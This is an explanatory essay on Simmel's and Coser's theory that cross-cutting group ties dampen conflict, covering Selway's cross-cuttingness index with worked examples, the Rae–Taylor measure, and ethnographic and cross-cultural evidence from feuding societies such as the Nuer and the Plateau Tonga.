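# Cross-cutting ties and conflict: Coser's thesis, its evidence, and whether it would hold between humans and AI systems

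## What Simmel and Coser claimed

The theory of cross-cutting cleavages holds that a society is less likely to split violently along a single line when its members belong to many overlapping groups, because opponents in one dispute are allies in another. The German sociologist Georg Simmel supplied most of the theory's ideas in the first decade of the twentieth century. Lewis Coser, a German-born American sociologist, gave it its best-known form in 1956.

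Suppose a town has 500 Catholic adults, who all weave cloth, and 500 Protestant adults, who all keep sheep. When weavers and shepherds quarrel over the price of wool, Catholics oppose Protestants. When the two churches quarrel over who should run the school, the sides are the same. A weaver who lost money over wool in the spring has one more reason to distrust the shepherds' church in the autumn, and nobody has a workmate or fellow worshipper on the other side.

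Now suppose that half of each congregation weaves and half keeps sheep, so that the town contains four groups of 250. There are still two quarrels, with 500 people on each side, but the two no longer divide the town along the same line. A Catholic weaver agrees with the Catholic shepherds about the school but not about wool, and with the Protestant weavers about wool but not about the school. Only the 250 Protestant shepherds oppose her on both questions. They make up a quarter of the town, whereas before, half the town opposed her on both.

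A cleavage is a division of a population into groups between which conflict may arise, such as religion, class or region. Two cleavages are reinforcing when they divide the population into nearly the same groups, as in the first town. They are cross-cutting when a person's group on one is little help in predicting their group on the other, as in the second. Most societies fall between these extremes, and political scientists have since built an index to measure where. A cross-cutting tie is a membership or relationship that joins people on opposite sides of a cleavage. In the second town, membership in the weavers' guild is such a tie between Catholics and Protestants.

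Salience is how much a cleavage matters to the people it divides at a given time. If the townspeople care a lot about religion and very little about wool, the even spread of trades across the churches may do little to reduce conflict. Onset is whether a violent conflict begins, and intensity is how severe it becomes.

The word "overlapping" could describe either town. *Georg Simmel's Theory of Intersecting Social Circles*, an LSU teaching page, describes circles as intersecting a lot when they contain mostly the same people, which it considers typical of small, homogeneous societies. In that sense, guild and church overlap completely in the first town. In the theory, however, "overlapping" means that each person belongs to several groups, and that those groups draw on different sets of people.

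### Simmel on conflict and on social circles

Simmel set out his ideas in two chapters of his *Soziologie* (1908), one on conflict and one on what he called the intersection of social circles. Both appeared in English in a single volume in 1955, *Conflict* and *The Web of Group-Affiliations*, but an American journal had already published an earlier version of the conflict chapter. In that version, *The Sociology of Conflict. I*, Simmel (1904) argued that conflict is itself a social bond and that the opposite of a bond is indifference. He held that a wholly harmonious group could not exist, and that if it did, it would have no life and no stable structure. He also argued that opposition makes some relationships bearable, since people put up with a tyrannical or tactless associate because they can resist, and would otherwise break off the relationship. Even a lawsuit, which both parties fight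 without mercy, rests on their common submission to the law and its rules of evidence.

None of this is yet a claim that crossing lines keep the peace, and part of the same essay suggests the opposite. Simmel thought that conflict between people who have much in common is usually more passionate than conflict between strangers. His examples include a dispute in Bern in 1875 over where Roman Catholics should hold their services. The pope would not let them use the church of the Old Catholics, who had recently broken with Rome, but allowed them to use a Reformed Protestant one. The Old Catholics were similar enough to blur the boundary between the two faiths, which was not a risk with the Reformed because their faith was so different.

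Simmel's explanation for this matters more to later work than his example does. He argued that two very different people deal with each other only over a single transaction, so a quarrel between them tends to stay confined to it. People who share nearly everything bring their whole personalities to each encounter, so even a trivial difference can spread to the rest of the relationship. A quarrel therefore tends to spread further when a relationship involves more of each person.

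Simmel's chapter on social circles traces the history of that quantity. Nicholas Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925), an early English digest of the work, sets out three stages. The medieval corporation absorbed a member's whole personality and demanded exclusive loyalty. Then, in a transitional stage, people belonged to circles nested one inside another. Modern people join associations for particular purposes, and each association involves only one side of them and leaves them free to join others. Spykman adds that these associations cut across the family, the local community and the nation. A person's memberships work like co-ordinates, in that the more there are, the less likely anyone else is to occupy the same position.

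The nested stage shows that the number of memberships does not matter by itself. Someone who belongs to a nation, a class within it and a subdivision of that class has three memberships but no tie to anybody outside the nation. In Spykman's account, such nested circles leave many people in identical positions. Only intersecting circles bring a person together with others who differ from them in some further respect.

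Simmel was mainly interested here in how crossing circles affect the individual. People who belong to several circles can express more of themselves, but they lose the certainty of belonging to only one group, and they may face conflict both with others and within themselves. One of his examples is marriage, which places a person in two families and forces them to conciliate as well as assert themselves. The other is merchants, who combine to defend prices, prestige and favourable laws while competing with one another. Each wages a hard struggle against people with whom, Spykman writes, he is strongly united for other purposes. In both examples people are opponents and associates at once, but neither example shows whether a society becomes more stable when it contains many such people.

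The American sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross argued briefly in *The Principles of Sociology* (1920) that many inner oppositions can hold a society together if they run in different directions, and that a society with a single split is in danger. This moves the claim from persons to societies. Ross offered no test of this striking claim, which implies that a new division could make an already divided country safer.

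### Coser's argument

Looking back on his book in 1987, Coser recalled that he had wanted to write his dissertation on all of Simmel's work, but his supervisor at Columbia, Robert K. Merton, thought this unsuitable. Coser settled on Simmel's chapter on conflict and tried to restate it in the light of some fifty years of later research. American sociology was then under the influence of Talcott Parsons, whose theory centred on common values and equilibrium. Coser had grown up in the Weimar Republic and spent the first year of the war in a French camp for enemy aliens, and he found that models of social harmony did not fit what he had seen. His book had little impact until the protest movements of the 1960s led students to look for a theory of conflict.

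Coser sets out the argument about crossing lines in the closing pages of *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He argues that people in a loosely knit group or an open society participate "segmentally", meaning that each group involves only part of their lives. A weaver's guild, for example, involves her working hours and her interest in wages but has no claim on her faith. Since people have many such partial involvements, they also have many partial conflicts, which criss-cross because the opponents differ from one conflict to the next. No single dispute can then absorb all of people's energies, so the society's hostility does not all build up along one line and cause a basic split.

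A second argument concerns timing. When people are allowed to voice a grievance as soon as they have it, the quarrel stays focused on what Coser calls "the facts of the case". Otherwise grievances pile up, and when a conflict does break out, people raise old resentments along with the new one.

Only the first of these two processes depends on crossing lines. In the town where every Catholic weaves and every Protestant keeps sheep, the council could allow frequent and open argument about wool and schools. Grievances would then accumulate more slowly or not at all, but every argument would still set the same people against each other. Coser says at one point that the multiplicity of conflicts in itself tends to check a breakdown of consensus. Read alone, that sentence would apply to this town too, but his fuller statement requires that the conflicts cross.

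He briefly adds a third benefit, which is that conflict with some people produces coalitions with others, bringing together individuals who were isolated from one another or even hostile. Protestant and Catholic weavers who have never spoken may meet for the first time because they are on the same side of a dispute over the price of wool.

Coser therefore predicts that conflicts in a flexible society will be less intense, though he expects a great many of them. He writes that "one may venture to say" that the multiplicity of conflicts "stands in inverse relation to their intensity". Counting strikes, lawsuits and angry meetings would be the wrong test of this claim, since the second town might well have more of all three than the first. Studies of civil war onset also test something slightly different from what Coser wrote. They bear on his claim if one assumes that low-intensity conflicts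 rarely escalate into organised killing, which seems reasonable but is an addition to his theory.

The step from partial involvement to mild conflict is the weakest one, and Simmel gives grounds for doubting it. He observed that a fight can become more relentless when people set personal feeling aside and fight purely for a cause. During the boycott of the Berlin breweries in 1894, Simmel noted, the two sides behaved without personal offensiveness, and two of the party leaders published their views in the same journal during the struggle. It was still one of the most intense local conflicts of the decade. The participants had kept their private selves out of it, much as Coser's segmental members do, and Simmel thought this made the struggle more intense. People who believe they act for something larger than themselves may spare neither themselves nor their opponents. So a conflict can involve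 only one side of a person and still be severe if that side is salient enough, and Coser's summary has no separate term for salience.

### The conditions Coser attached

In Coser's account, whether crossing lines of division calm a conflict depends on what people are fighting about and on the structure of the group in which they fight. He warns that these two factors are not independent.

One condition is that the society tolerates conflict and has institutions for conducting it, such as courts or bargaining. Coser notes that some societies restrict the expression of rival claims even though their members are only partly involved in any one group, and that no society permits every claim at once. Rigid societies tend to rely on what he calls safety-valve institutions, which offer people a substitute target for their anger. These release tension but leave its cause in place, so they are a poor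 replacement for open dispute. Coser concludes that the danger to a rigid society comes from the rigidity itself, which lets hostility build up and then divide the society along one major line when it breaks out.

The dispute must also not challenge the shared basis of the relationship. Catholics and Protestants who argue over seats on the school board both accept that there should be a board and that members of both churches may sit on it. If one side holds that the other has no right to live in the town, the argument is about the basis itself, and Coser expects such conflicts to threaten the structure. This condition is sensible, but it can make the theory hard to test, because after a society has broken apart, someone can always say that the conflict must have been about the basis. The condition is useful only if an observer can identify such disputes beforehand.

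Coser, following Simmel closely, argued that conflict works differently in close-knit groups, where frequent contact and deep personal involvement produce both affection and hostility. Members suppress the hostility because they feel that showing it would endanger their intimate relationship. When conflict does break out, it is especially fierce, partly because stored grievances surface together and partly because members have their whole personalities at stake. A family firm or a small sect may therefore split more bitterly than a large trade association.

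Groups in continued struggle with outsiders come to resemble close-knit ones. They demand their members' full commitment, tolerate little departure from unity, and deal with internal conflict by splitting or forcing dissenters out. This weakens the protection that cross-cutting ties offer, which depends on people committing only part of themselves to each group. If the Catholics of the second town came to see themselves as under siege, their church would press the Catholic weavers to leave the mixed guild, and the ties that had restrained the conflict would be lost early. Coser's reasoning therefore implies that cross-cutting ties should do more to keep a conflict from becoming severe than to calm one that already is.

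### Four mechanisms

Later writers drew four mechanisms from these ideas. The first is divided loyalty. People with obligations or attachments on both sides of a dispute have reason to hold back or press for a settlement, as anthropologists reported from feuding societies. The second is shifting coalitions, in which people show restraint because they expect to need today's opponent as an ally on the next question. Political scientists trace this idea from James Madison to David Truman and Robert Dahl. The third is obstructed recruitment. When the members of a group differ in class, region or religion, organisers of a violent movement struggle to recruit them because an appeal that rouses some does not move others. The fourth is communication through shared organisations. People on opposite sides of a divide who belong to the same firm, union or club can check rumours and settle disputes before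 they turn violent.

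## Measuring how far group lines cross

The two towns each have 500 Catholics and 500 weavers, so a census that counted religion and trade separately would show no difference between them. They differ in how many Catholics are weavers, and measuring this for a whole country requires data on both memberships for the same people. Many governments do not ask about ethnicity or race, and the raw records of those that do are hard to obtain, so for a long time the theory had no cross-national figures to support it.

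The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a measure of how far group lines cross in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). Researchers seem to have used it only for a couple of comparisons between cities in the 1970s, according to *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway, 2011). Selway introduced his own index and calculated it for more than 120 countries from public opinion surveys.

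Most statistical work on ethnic division had relied instead on fractionalisation, which is the probability that two people drawn at random belong to different groups:

F = 1 − Σp²

Here p is a group's share of the population, and Σ means adding up the squared shares of all the groups. Both towns have F = 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 for religion, and the same value for trade. Some studies put two such numbers into the same statistical model, but that would not distinguish the two towns.

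### Why counting subgroups fails

An obvious fix is to apply the same formula to combinations of groups, such as Catholic weavers and Protestant shepherds. Selway calls the result subgroup fractionalisation and tries it on two imaginary societies structured like the two towns. In both, the people are split evenly between Blue and Green, and between the Alpha and Beta religions. In Saturn, every Blue is Alpha and every Green is Beta, so there are two subgroups, each with half the population, and the score is 0.5. In Jupiter, each colour is split evenly between the religions, so there are four subgroups, each with a quarter of the population, and the score is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75.

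The difference between the scores is not useful, because scholars commonly read high fractionalisation as a sign of more potential for conflict, which would make Jupiter the more dangerous society. Reversing the scale would not help either, because the formula depends only on the size of the subgroups, not on which groups combine to form them. If all the Blues in Saturn converted to Beta, they would share a religion with the Greens, with whom they previously had neither colour nor religion in common. Yet the society would still consist of two equal subgroups and still score 0.5. Selway therefore made sensitivity to the identity of the subgroups his basic requirement for any measure of crossing.

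### Selway's index

In Selway's definition, two cleavages cross perfectly when every group on one has the same distribution across the groups on the other, which statisticians call independence. The groups need not be equal in size. In a third imaginary society, Mercury, 40% of people are Blue and 60% Green, and a fifth of each colour follow the Alpha religion while the rest are Beta. Most people in Mercury are Green and most are Beta, but knowing a person's colour doesn't help in guessing their religion.

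The index compares a real population with an independent one. For each combination of groups, let O be the number of people observed and E the number one would expect under independence, which is the first group's share times the second group's share times the total. The chi-square statistic adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The cross-cuttingness index is then

CC = 1 − √(χ² / (n·m))

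where n is the number of people in the table and m is one less than the number of groups on whichever cleavage has fewer. The largest value χ² can reach is n·m, so the square root, known as Cramér's V, always lies between 0 and 1. Selway subtracts it from 1 so that higher scores mean more crossing.

Suppose Saturn has 1,000 people. If the two groupings were independent, each of the four combinations would have 250 people. Instead, there are 500 Blue Alphas, 500 Green Betas and nobody else. Each combination differs from its expected count by 250 and contributes 250² / 250 = 250 to χ², so χ² = 1,000. With n = 1,000 and m = 1, CC = 1 − √1 = 0. In Jupiter, every combination has the expected 250 people, so χ² = 0 and CC = 1.

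Selway's worked example from a real country is Switzerland, where he uses 1,088 people from the 1996 World Values Survey. The table has five categories for the language people speak at home and seven for religion. German speakers lean slightly Protestant (297 to 209 Catholics) and French speakers lean Catholic (200 to 135). Italian speakers are almost all Catholic. Under independence one would expect about 76 Italian-speaking Protestants, and the survey found one. That combination alone adds 74 to χ², which comes to 381.20 over all 35 combinations. Language has fewer categories than religion, so m = 4, and

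CC = 1 − √(381.20 / (1,088 × 4)) = 1 − √0.0876 = 0.704

Selway's formula and result both include the square root, but his prose description of these steps omits it. Following the description would give 0.912.

The Swiss score depends a good deal on how the categories are drawn. Seven people account for about 169 of the χ² of 381.20: one Hindu, three Muslims and three Orthodox Christians who speak a language other than the four the table names. If language and religion were independent, we would expect fewer than one such person in total, and χ² grows quickly when the expected number is tiny. Dropping the small categories, so that only French, German and Italian speakers who are Protestant or Catholic remain (1,027 of the 1,088 people), lowers CC to about 0.57. This is because having only two religions reduces m from 4 to 1, which outweighs the fall in χ².

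Selway included every category that a survey recorded, even one with a single member, and averaged the scores when a country had several surveys. Surveys of the same country agreed fairly well, with average standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.076 depending on the measure. The gap between 0.70 and 0.57 is larger, and it comes from a single survey. Small differences in CC between countries should probably carry little weight, at least where the lists of categories differ. Selway published the underlying tables so other researchers could group the categories differently.

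### The Rae–Taylor measure

Rae and Taylor counted pairs of people. Their measure is the share of all pairs who are together on one cleavage and apart on the other. For a large population it equals

2F(xy) − F(x) − F(y)

where F(x) and F(y) are the fractionalisation scores of the two cleavages and F(xy) is subgroup fractionalisation. Saturn scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because any two people there share either everything or nothing. Jupiter scores 2 × 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

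The Rae–Taylor score is close to a literal count of Coser's opponents who are also allies. Unlike CC, it also depends on group sizes. In Mercury, F(x) is 0.48, F(y) is 0.32 and F(xy) is 0.646, so the Rae–Taylor score is 0.49. CC is 1 in both Mercury and Jupiter. The two measures differ widely when one group dominates. In a country where 95% of people speak one language, and 95% of each language group follow the same religion, CC is still 1, but the Rae–Taylor score is only 0.17 because most pairs of people share both language and religion.

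A low Rae–Taylor score can therefore mean either that the lines coincide or that hardly anybody is on the other side of them. Selway alters Mercury so that four-fifths of the Blues are Alpha while four-fifths of the Greens remain Beta, which means colour now predicts religion well. Subgroup fractionalisation stays at 0.646 because the subgroups have only traded sizes, but CC falls from 1 to 0.41 and the Rae–Taylor score falls from 0.49 to 0.32. The latter is still almost twice the score of the country with the 95% majorities, where language does not predict religion. CC is the better measure of whether two lines coincide, and the Rae–Taylor score is the better measure of how many people stand in a mixed relationship to one another.

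Across real countries, CC and the Rae–Taylor measure have a correlation of only 0.32 for language and religion, and above a CC of about 0.5 the Rae–Taylor score can take almost any value. The choice of measure can change a finding. In Selway's regressions of economic growth between 1972 and 2003, more crossing between language and religion was associated with faster growth when he used CC. With the Rae–Taylor measure, which he calls cross-fractionalisation, the relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

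### Scores around the world

Selway's data cover five cleavages (race, language or ethnicity, religion, region and income), taken two at a time, so a country has several CC scores, which can differ widely. South Africa, for example, has a low score for the pairing of race and income because white South Africans have much higher average incomes than black South Africans.

Selway obtained scores for 124 of the 168 countries with more than 400,000 people. The scores cover all of Europe but only 20 of 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 18 of 27 in the Middle East and North Africa. The missing countries are poorer, with an average GDP per head of about $6,500 against $12,100 for those covered, and some have had civil wars, which make polling harder. His data page, *Cross Cutting Cleavages Data*, lists 155 countries in a later version.

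For the crossing of ethnicity and religion, Selway reports these regional figures:

| Region | Countries | Mean CC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | 22 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 21 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 11 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Asia-Pacific | 18 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Western Europe, North America and Oceania | 28 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
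| Eastern Europe and former Soviet bloc | 22 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Selway's text gives the Latin American mean as 0.991, but that cannot be right if one of the 22 countries scores 0.76 and none can score above 1. Israel has the lowest score, since its Arabic speakers are overwhelmingly Muslim and its Hebrew speakers almost all Jewish. Selway attributes the low average in eastern Europe to the boundary between Catholicism and Orthodoxy, which runs through the region. A minority that extends across the border from a neighbouring state often belongs to a different church from the majority.

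Selway attributes the Latin American figure to the strength of Catholicism, which people of every ethnic group share. A common religion may well help to hold a country together, but Coser's argument depends on a second dispute, and religion is unlikely to cause one where nearly everyone is Catholic. The same problem is milder in Sub-Saharan Africa, where either Christianity or Islam predominates in most countries. Scores there are fairly high, except in Nigeria and Ghana, where both religions are large.

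### What the indices assume

One of the assumptions Selway sets out for CC is that each person belongs to exactly one group on each cleavage. He considers this especially doubtful in melting-pot countries such as the United States. Researchers have to record the child of a Catholic and a Protestant as one or the other, or else in a separate category. Such a person may have stronger divided loyalties than anyone else in the town, so the index can miss some of the people the theory is about. CC also counts each person once, which is simpler for humans than for AI systems that run as many copies.

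CC also assumes that all the groups on a cleavage are equally far apart. If a survey lists two Protestant denominations separately, CC treats the difference between them the same as the difference between Protestants and Muslims. *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict* (Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) shows how much this assumption can hide, using the Rae–Taylor measure on three equal factions. In the simplest case, factions A, B and C answer two yes-or-no questions. If B and C agree on both and A opposes them on both, the score is 0. If C joins A on one question, the score rises to 2/3, because two of the three pairs now agree on one question and disagree on the other.

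They then allow positions to vary by degree. On a map of two policy questions, faction A wants (0, 0), B wants (1, 1) and C wants (−2, 2). A and B are closest, so they govern together and set policy halfway between them, about 2.9 units from what C wants. No two factions hold the same position on either question, so the Rae–Taylor score is 0. If C's preference moves to (−2, 1), C agrees with B on the second question, the score rises to 1/3, and C's distance from the policy falls to about 2.5. If C's preference moves to (0, 4) instead, C agrees with A on the first question and the score also rises to 1/3, but the distance grows to about 3.5. The same increase in the score leaves the excluded faction better off in one case and worse off in the other.

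Some researchers have tried to measure the distance between groups directly. James Fearon used the structural distance between languages as a proxy for the cultural distance between the groups that speak them, but Selway knew of no similar scale for race or religion. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, instead defined culture as norms, values and attitudes, which they measured with surveys in 76 countries. By their definition, ethnicity and culture overlap to the extent that cultural differences are between ethnic groups rather than within them. The overlap can be low even in a country with many ethnic groups, if members of each group disagree among themselves about as much as they disagree with outsiders.

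CC also treats every cleavage as equally salient. A town where trade and religion cross perfectly scores 1 even if nobody cares about differences in trade. Selway notes that one could weight the cleavages, and that scholars have estimated salience from newspaper coverage in Africa and India. It is less clear how the weights should affect the score. As Gordon and colleagues recount, Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1972 that a second cleavage has to matter politically before it can moderate the first. Robert Dahl had argued in 1966 that crossing lines encourage conciliation only if people feel some of them less strongly than others. Gordon and colleagues present these as competing claims, but both could be true if the second cleavage has to matter less than the first but still matter.

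Finally, CC compares only two cleavages at a time, so it can miss important differences that appear only when three or more are considered together. Suppose the second town also has a northern and a southern district, and that every combination of religion, trade and district is equally common. Each of the eight kinds of people then has an eighth of the town as opponents on all three questions. Now suppose that Catholic weavers and Protestant shepherds all live in the north, and Catholic shepherds and Protestant weavers all live in the south. Every pair of cleavages still has a CC of 1, but nobody has an opponent on all three questions. Selway hoped to extend his index to three and four cleavages, but noted that statisticians had not agreed on the best way to measure independence among more than two variables.

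Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen (2025), in *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe*, use a measure that does accept more than two. They start from the correlations between political parties' positions on D policy dimensions, such as economics and culture. From these they calculate D eigenvalues, written λ, which describe how much of the variation lies along each of D uncorrelated directions. The effective number of dimensions is

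ED = Π (λ/D)^(−λ/D)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all D eigenvalues together. With two uncorrelated dimensions each λ/D is one half and ED = 2, which means that the divides cross fully. With two perfectly correlated dimensions the values are 1 and 0, and ED = 1. The measure describes what parties stand for and not which groups people belong to, so a country could score high on ED and low on CC. Because it starts from correlations between pairs of dimensions, it would also give both versions of the three-question town the same score, 3.

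## Divided loyalties in feuding societies

Selway's index and the alternatives to it record which groups people belong to. The theory also requires that these memberships change how people behave when a fight starts, and anthropologists looked for such behaviour in societies that had no police, courts or chiefs. In many of these societies, a killing obliges the dead man's relatives to take revenge on the killer or one of the killer's kin. Some of those relatives may have divided loyalties because they have a wife, a mother or close neighbours on the other side.

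### The Nuer

The best-known account of this is *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), which began as a radio lecture by the social anthropologist Max Gluckman. Gluckman reworked his colleague E. E. Evans-Pritchard's findings on the Nuer, who herd cattle on the plains of the upper Nile. Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* (1940) drew on four expeditions, which the colonial government largely paid for. Gluckman acknowledged that the argument he took from this material was not one Evans-Pritchard had set out to make.

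Nuer tribes could number 60,000 people or more and had no rulers. Everyone knew how many cattle a man owed for a bride, an adultery or a death, but nobody had the authority to summon a wrongdoer or make him pay. In the rains the plain flooded and people kept to villages on higher ground. In the driest months they had to gather with their herds around the remaining water. Groups that had spent months apart shared a camp, and some had to drive their cattle across other people's land to reach the water. Neighbours therefore needed to be on reasonable terms. Gluckman observed that needing friendship is not enough to produce it, and he looked for which people would push for peace after a killing.

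When a man was killed, his agnates, meaning his relatives through the male line, had to kill in return or obtain cattle as compensation. Agnates also owned a herd together and inherited from one another. In principle this made them a united group, but many of them had something to lose from a feud.

Some Nuer men lived away from their father's kin. Men often quarrelled at home and went to live with their mother's brother, and a widow might take her sons to a distant village. If such a man's relatives killed one of his new neighbours, the avengers could kill him in the killer's place. He could flee, but he would leave behind most of what he had built up there. Gluckman supposed that he would urge his relatives to offer cattle in compensation and that they would listen because his life was at risk, though Gluckman admitted that Evans-Pritchard did not report this. A relative of the victim who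 lived among the killer's people had a similar reason to urge his own kin to accept. Either man might also have to fight against his own kin, since the whole local community turned out for a battle.

Husbands had a different stake. A Nuer man could not marry within his clan or marry any woman he could trace kinship to within six generations, so the men of one lineage had to marry into nearly every other lineage nearby. A wife stayed attached to her own family and could make life unpleasant for a husband who quarrelled with them. Her brother had a duty to help her children, and the Nuer believed his curse could ruin a nephew's cattle, crops and hunting. A man who joined a feud against his in-laws therefore put his children's prospects at risk. His brothers did not face the same risk, because their wives came from other lineages.

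Evans-Pritchard had stressed that these ties connected one vengeance group to another. Gluckman added that they also weakened each group from inside, since its members wanted peace with different outsiders. Readers have disagreed about what he meant. In an exchange with Maurice Glickman over *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, J. Y. Okamura objected to Glickman's summary, which said that the geographical scattering of agnates reduces conflict. Okamura replied that Gluckman meant the competing claims of kinship, marriage and community together, and quoted his remark that a man's several loyalties "strike at the strength of his loyalty to any one group". To test the idea, researchers should look at where men live if scattering is what reduces conflict, but marriage between groups should be enough if any competing claim can reduce it.

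The Nuer also had a mediator, called the man of the earth. He had no power to compel anyone, but a killer could shelter with him. The killer could not eat or drink until the mediator had let the dead man's blood out of the killer's body. The mediator then negotiated with the bereaved family, who were expected to refuse compensation proudly and to give way when he threatened to curse them. This let people who already wanted a settlement accept one without seeming weak. Evans-Pritchard never saw it happen, though he collected stories about the terrible effects of the curse.

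Gluckman claimed only that ties put pressure on people to settle, and he acknowledged that this pressure sometimes failed, even between neighbours. It weakened with distance, because people seldom married far away and had no need to share water with the far side of the tribe. He also noted that the same ties caused many of the quarrels, since people argued with their in-laws and neighbours over cattle, land and women. He explained convincingly why certain people would want peace, but without a count of killings, feuds and settlements, he could not show how often they got it, or whether Nuer with many in-laws on the other side settled sooner than Nuer with few.

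### A killing among the Plateau Tonga

Gluckman thought the clearest African case came from Elizabeth Colson's work among the Tonga of Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), which she described in "Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society" (*Africa*, 1953). In Gluckman's summary, a man of the Antelope clan killed a man of the Lion clan. The British authorities imprisoned the killer, but the Lions broke off all relations with the Antelopes who lived near them.

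Several groups suffered from this. Neighbours ostracised Antelope men who lived in Lion villages, and the men told Colson that in earlier times they would have fled. Women who had married into the other clan could no longer live with their husbands or cook for them, which upset the husbands. Then the child of an Antelope mother and a Lion father died. A diviner blamed the dead man's ghost, saying it was angry that the Antelopes had not paid for his death. The mother pressed her male relatives to settle. They made an offer through people related to the Lions by marriage, and the two clans made peace in return for a promise of cattle.

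In this case, unlike the Nuer one, an observer could follow the pressure from person to person. The woman had lost a child and believed she might lose others. Her brothers and uncles could end the danger by giving up cattle, and relatives by marriage could carry the offer because both sides would receive them.

The case is weaker as evidence that divided loyalties prevent killing. The British had already removed the murderer and would presumably have punished anyone who took revenge, so the Lions had a strong reason to refrain whatever their family ties. The ties did help turn a hostile silence into a settlement, but not straight away. The ostracised men and separated couples had been suffering for some time before the child's death prompted the settlement.

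### Where related men live

One or two well-described societies cannot settle the question, because an anthropologist may have picked them because they fit neatly. Other researchers therefore compared many societies. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (Ember and Ember, 2004) explains the usual procedure. Two people who do not know the hypothesis read the ethnographic descriptions of each society and turn the wording into ranks. A society where murder is "practically unheard of", for example, gets a lower score than one where it is "not uncommon". The researchers then discard the societies on which the two readers differed widely. The Embers also left out most societies that a colonial power had pacified, since their low rates of war are weak evidence about their own institutions. Among the rest, more than 70% had war every year and fewer than 10% had little or none. These studies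 can therefore explain why some societies fight more often than others, but they include very few peaceful societies.

Much of this research concerns where couples live after marriage. If brides move to their husbands' homes (patrilocal residence), brothers and male cousins live near each other all their lives, whereas if husbands move, related men end up in different villages. Gluckman's reasoning implies that the second arrangement should be more peaceful, because an attack on another village is likely to endanger a brother of one of the attackers.

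In 1957, Robert Murphy described the Mundurucú of the Brazilian Amazon. They traced descent through men, but husbands went to live with their wives' families, so the men of each clan were spread over many villages. Murphy reported little open fighting among the Mundurucú but frequent raids against other peoples. He argued that a fight between villages would have set kinsmen against each other, and that the men directed their hostility outwards. The case fits the thesis, but constant war with outsiders could also have kept the Mundurucú united, and one society is not enough to separate the two explanations.

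H. U. E. Thoden van Velzen and W. van Wetering tested the idea in 1960 by comparing many societies. They found more violence within societies where men lived among their male kin, in what they called power groups. Keith Otterbein later brought together two of his studies, each with a sample of 50 societies, in *Cross-Cultural Studies of Armed Combat*. He distinguished feuding (blood revenge within a political community) from internal war (fighting between political communities that share a culture). Both were more common in societies with local groups of related men, which he called fraternal interest groups.

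The most detailed recent test, Grueter and White's *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration* (2014), supports the same conclusion. It used a standard sample of 186 mostly preindustrial societies from around the world, 152 of which had a rating for war between communities of the same society. The ratings ran from 1 (rare or absent) to 17 (almost constant). Grueter and White adjusted for the tendency of neighbouring peoples and speakers of related languages to resemble one another. Patrilocal societies had somewhat more internal war (a standardised coefficient of 0.18), although Grueter and White had predicted less. The relationship was stronger where war with outsiders was also frequent.

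So three comparative studies support the part of the thesis that concerns residence, but none shows that divided loyalty is the reason. Brothers who live together can gather a war party quickly, which would make fighting easier even if no man in the society had a relative on the other side. Internal war may also lead to patrilocal residence, rather than the reverse. Grueter and White quote an argument by the Embers that families who expect attacks from neighbouring communities want to keep their sons at home to defend them.

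In *Internal and External Conflict and Violence*, the political scientist Marc Howard Ross (1985) directly examined cross-cutting ties in 90 preindustrial societies. Societies with more internal conflict tended to have more external conflict, though the relationship was only moderate. The strength and pattern of cross-cutting ties differed greatly between societies where the two kinds of conflict rose and fell together and societies where they were independent. But psychocultural factors, meaning the dispositions a society's members acquired, best predicted its overall level of conflict, while social structure mainly determined whether people attacked insiders, outsiders or both. These findings give the thesis qualified support. If Ross is right, ties across group lines may redirect violence more than they reduce it, which is close to what Murphy described among the Mundurucú.

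Grueter and White reject another part of Ross's theory, that violence begins within a society and spreads outwards. In one set of ratings, 40 societies fought outsiders more often than they fought internally, and 8 fought internally more often. These counts make Ross's sequence look less likely, but they come from a single description of each society, so they cannot show which kind of war started first.

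### Marriage between communities

The evidence for the thesis is weakest on marriage, even though Gluckman regarded the ban on marrying within the clan as the main source of division inside vengeance groups. In 1979 Gay Elizabeth Kang compared levels of feuding in societies whose members had to marry outside their group and societies whose members married within it. Grueter and White report that she found no support for the idea that marrying out brings peace. David Hayano had also found no calming effect in his work of the early 1970s among the Tauna Awa of New Guinea.

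Grueter and White also tested marriage. They sorted societies into five classes, from those where at least 90% of marriages took place within the local community to those where at most 10% did. A society's class did not help predict its level of internal war, and they dropped the variable from their model. More food trade between communities went with less war, but the relationship fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

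The main result on the other side concerns foraging societies. In a study by Raymond Kelly (2000), cited by Grueter and White, war was relatively infrequent where more than 60% of marriages joined different local communities. Aaron Podolefsky suggested in 1984 that fighting had increased in parts of highland New Guinea because marriage between tribes had declined during and after colonial rule.

Both findings are open to the objection that peace may produce the marriages. Families negotiating a match have to meet, agree on payments and expect to stay on good terms, which is difficult during a war. Groups also choose in-laws with politics in mind. Grueter and White mention the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands, who used marriages to create the alliances they wanted. Marriages in such a place would largely reflect existing friendships.

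This objection weakens Kelly's result more than it helps to explain Kang's. If peace leads to marriage, the two should appear together in the data even when marriage has no effect. Kang looked for that association and did not find it, and neither did Grueter and White. Only a bias in the opposite direction could reconcile the thesis with their results, and there is a plausible one. Gluckman mentions African peoples who say that they marry their enemies. If groups arrange marriages where they fear war, they will have the most in-laws among their most dangerous neighbours, which will hide any calming effect.

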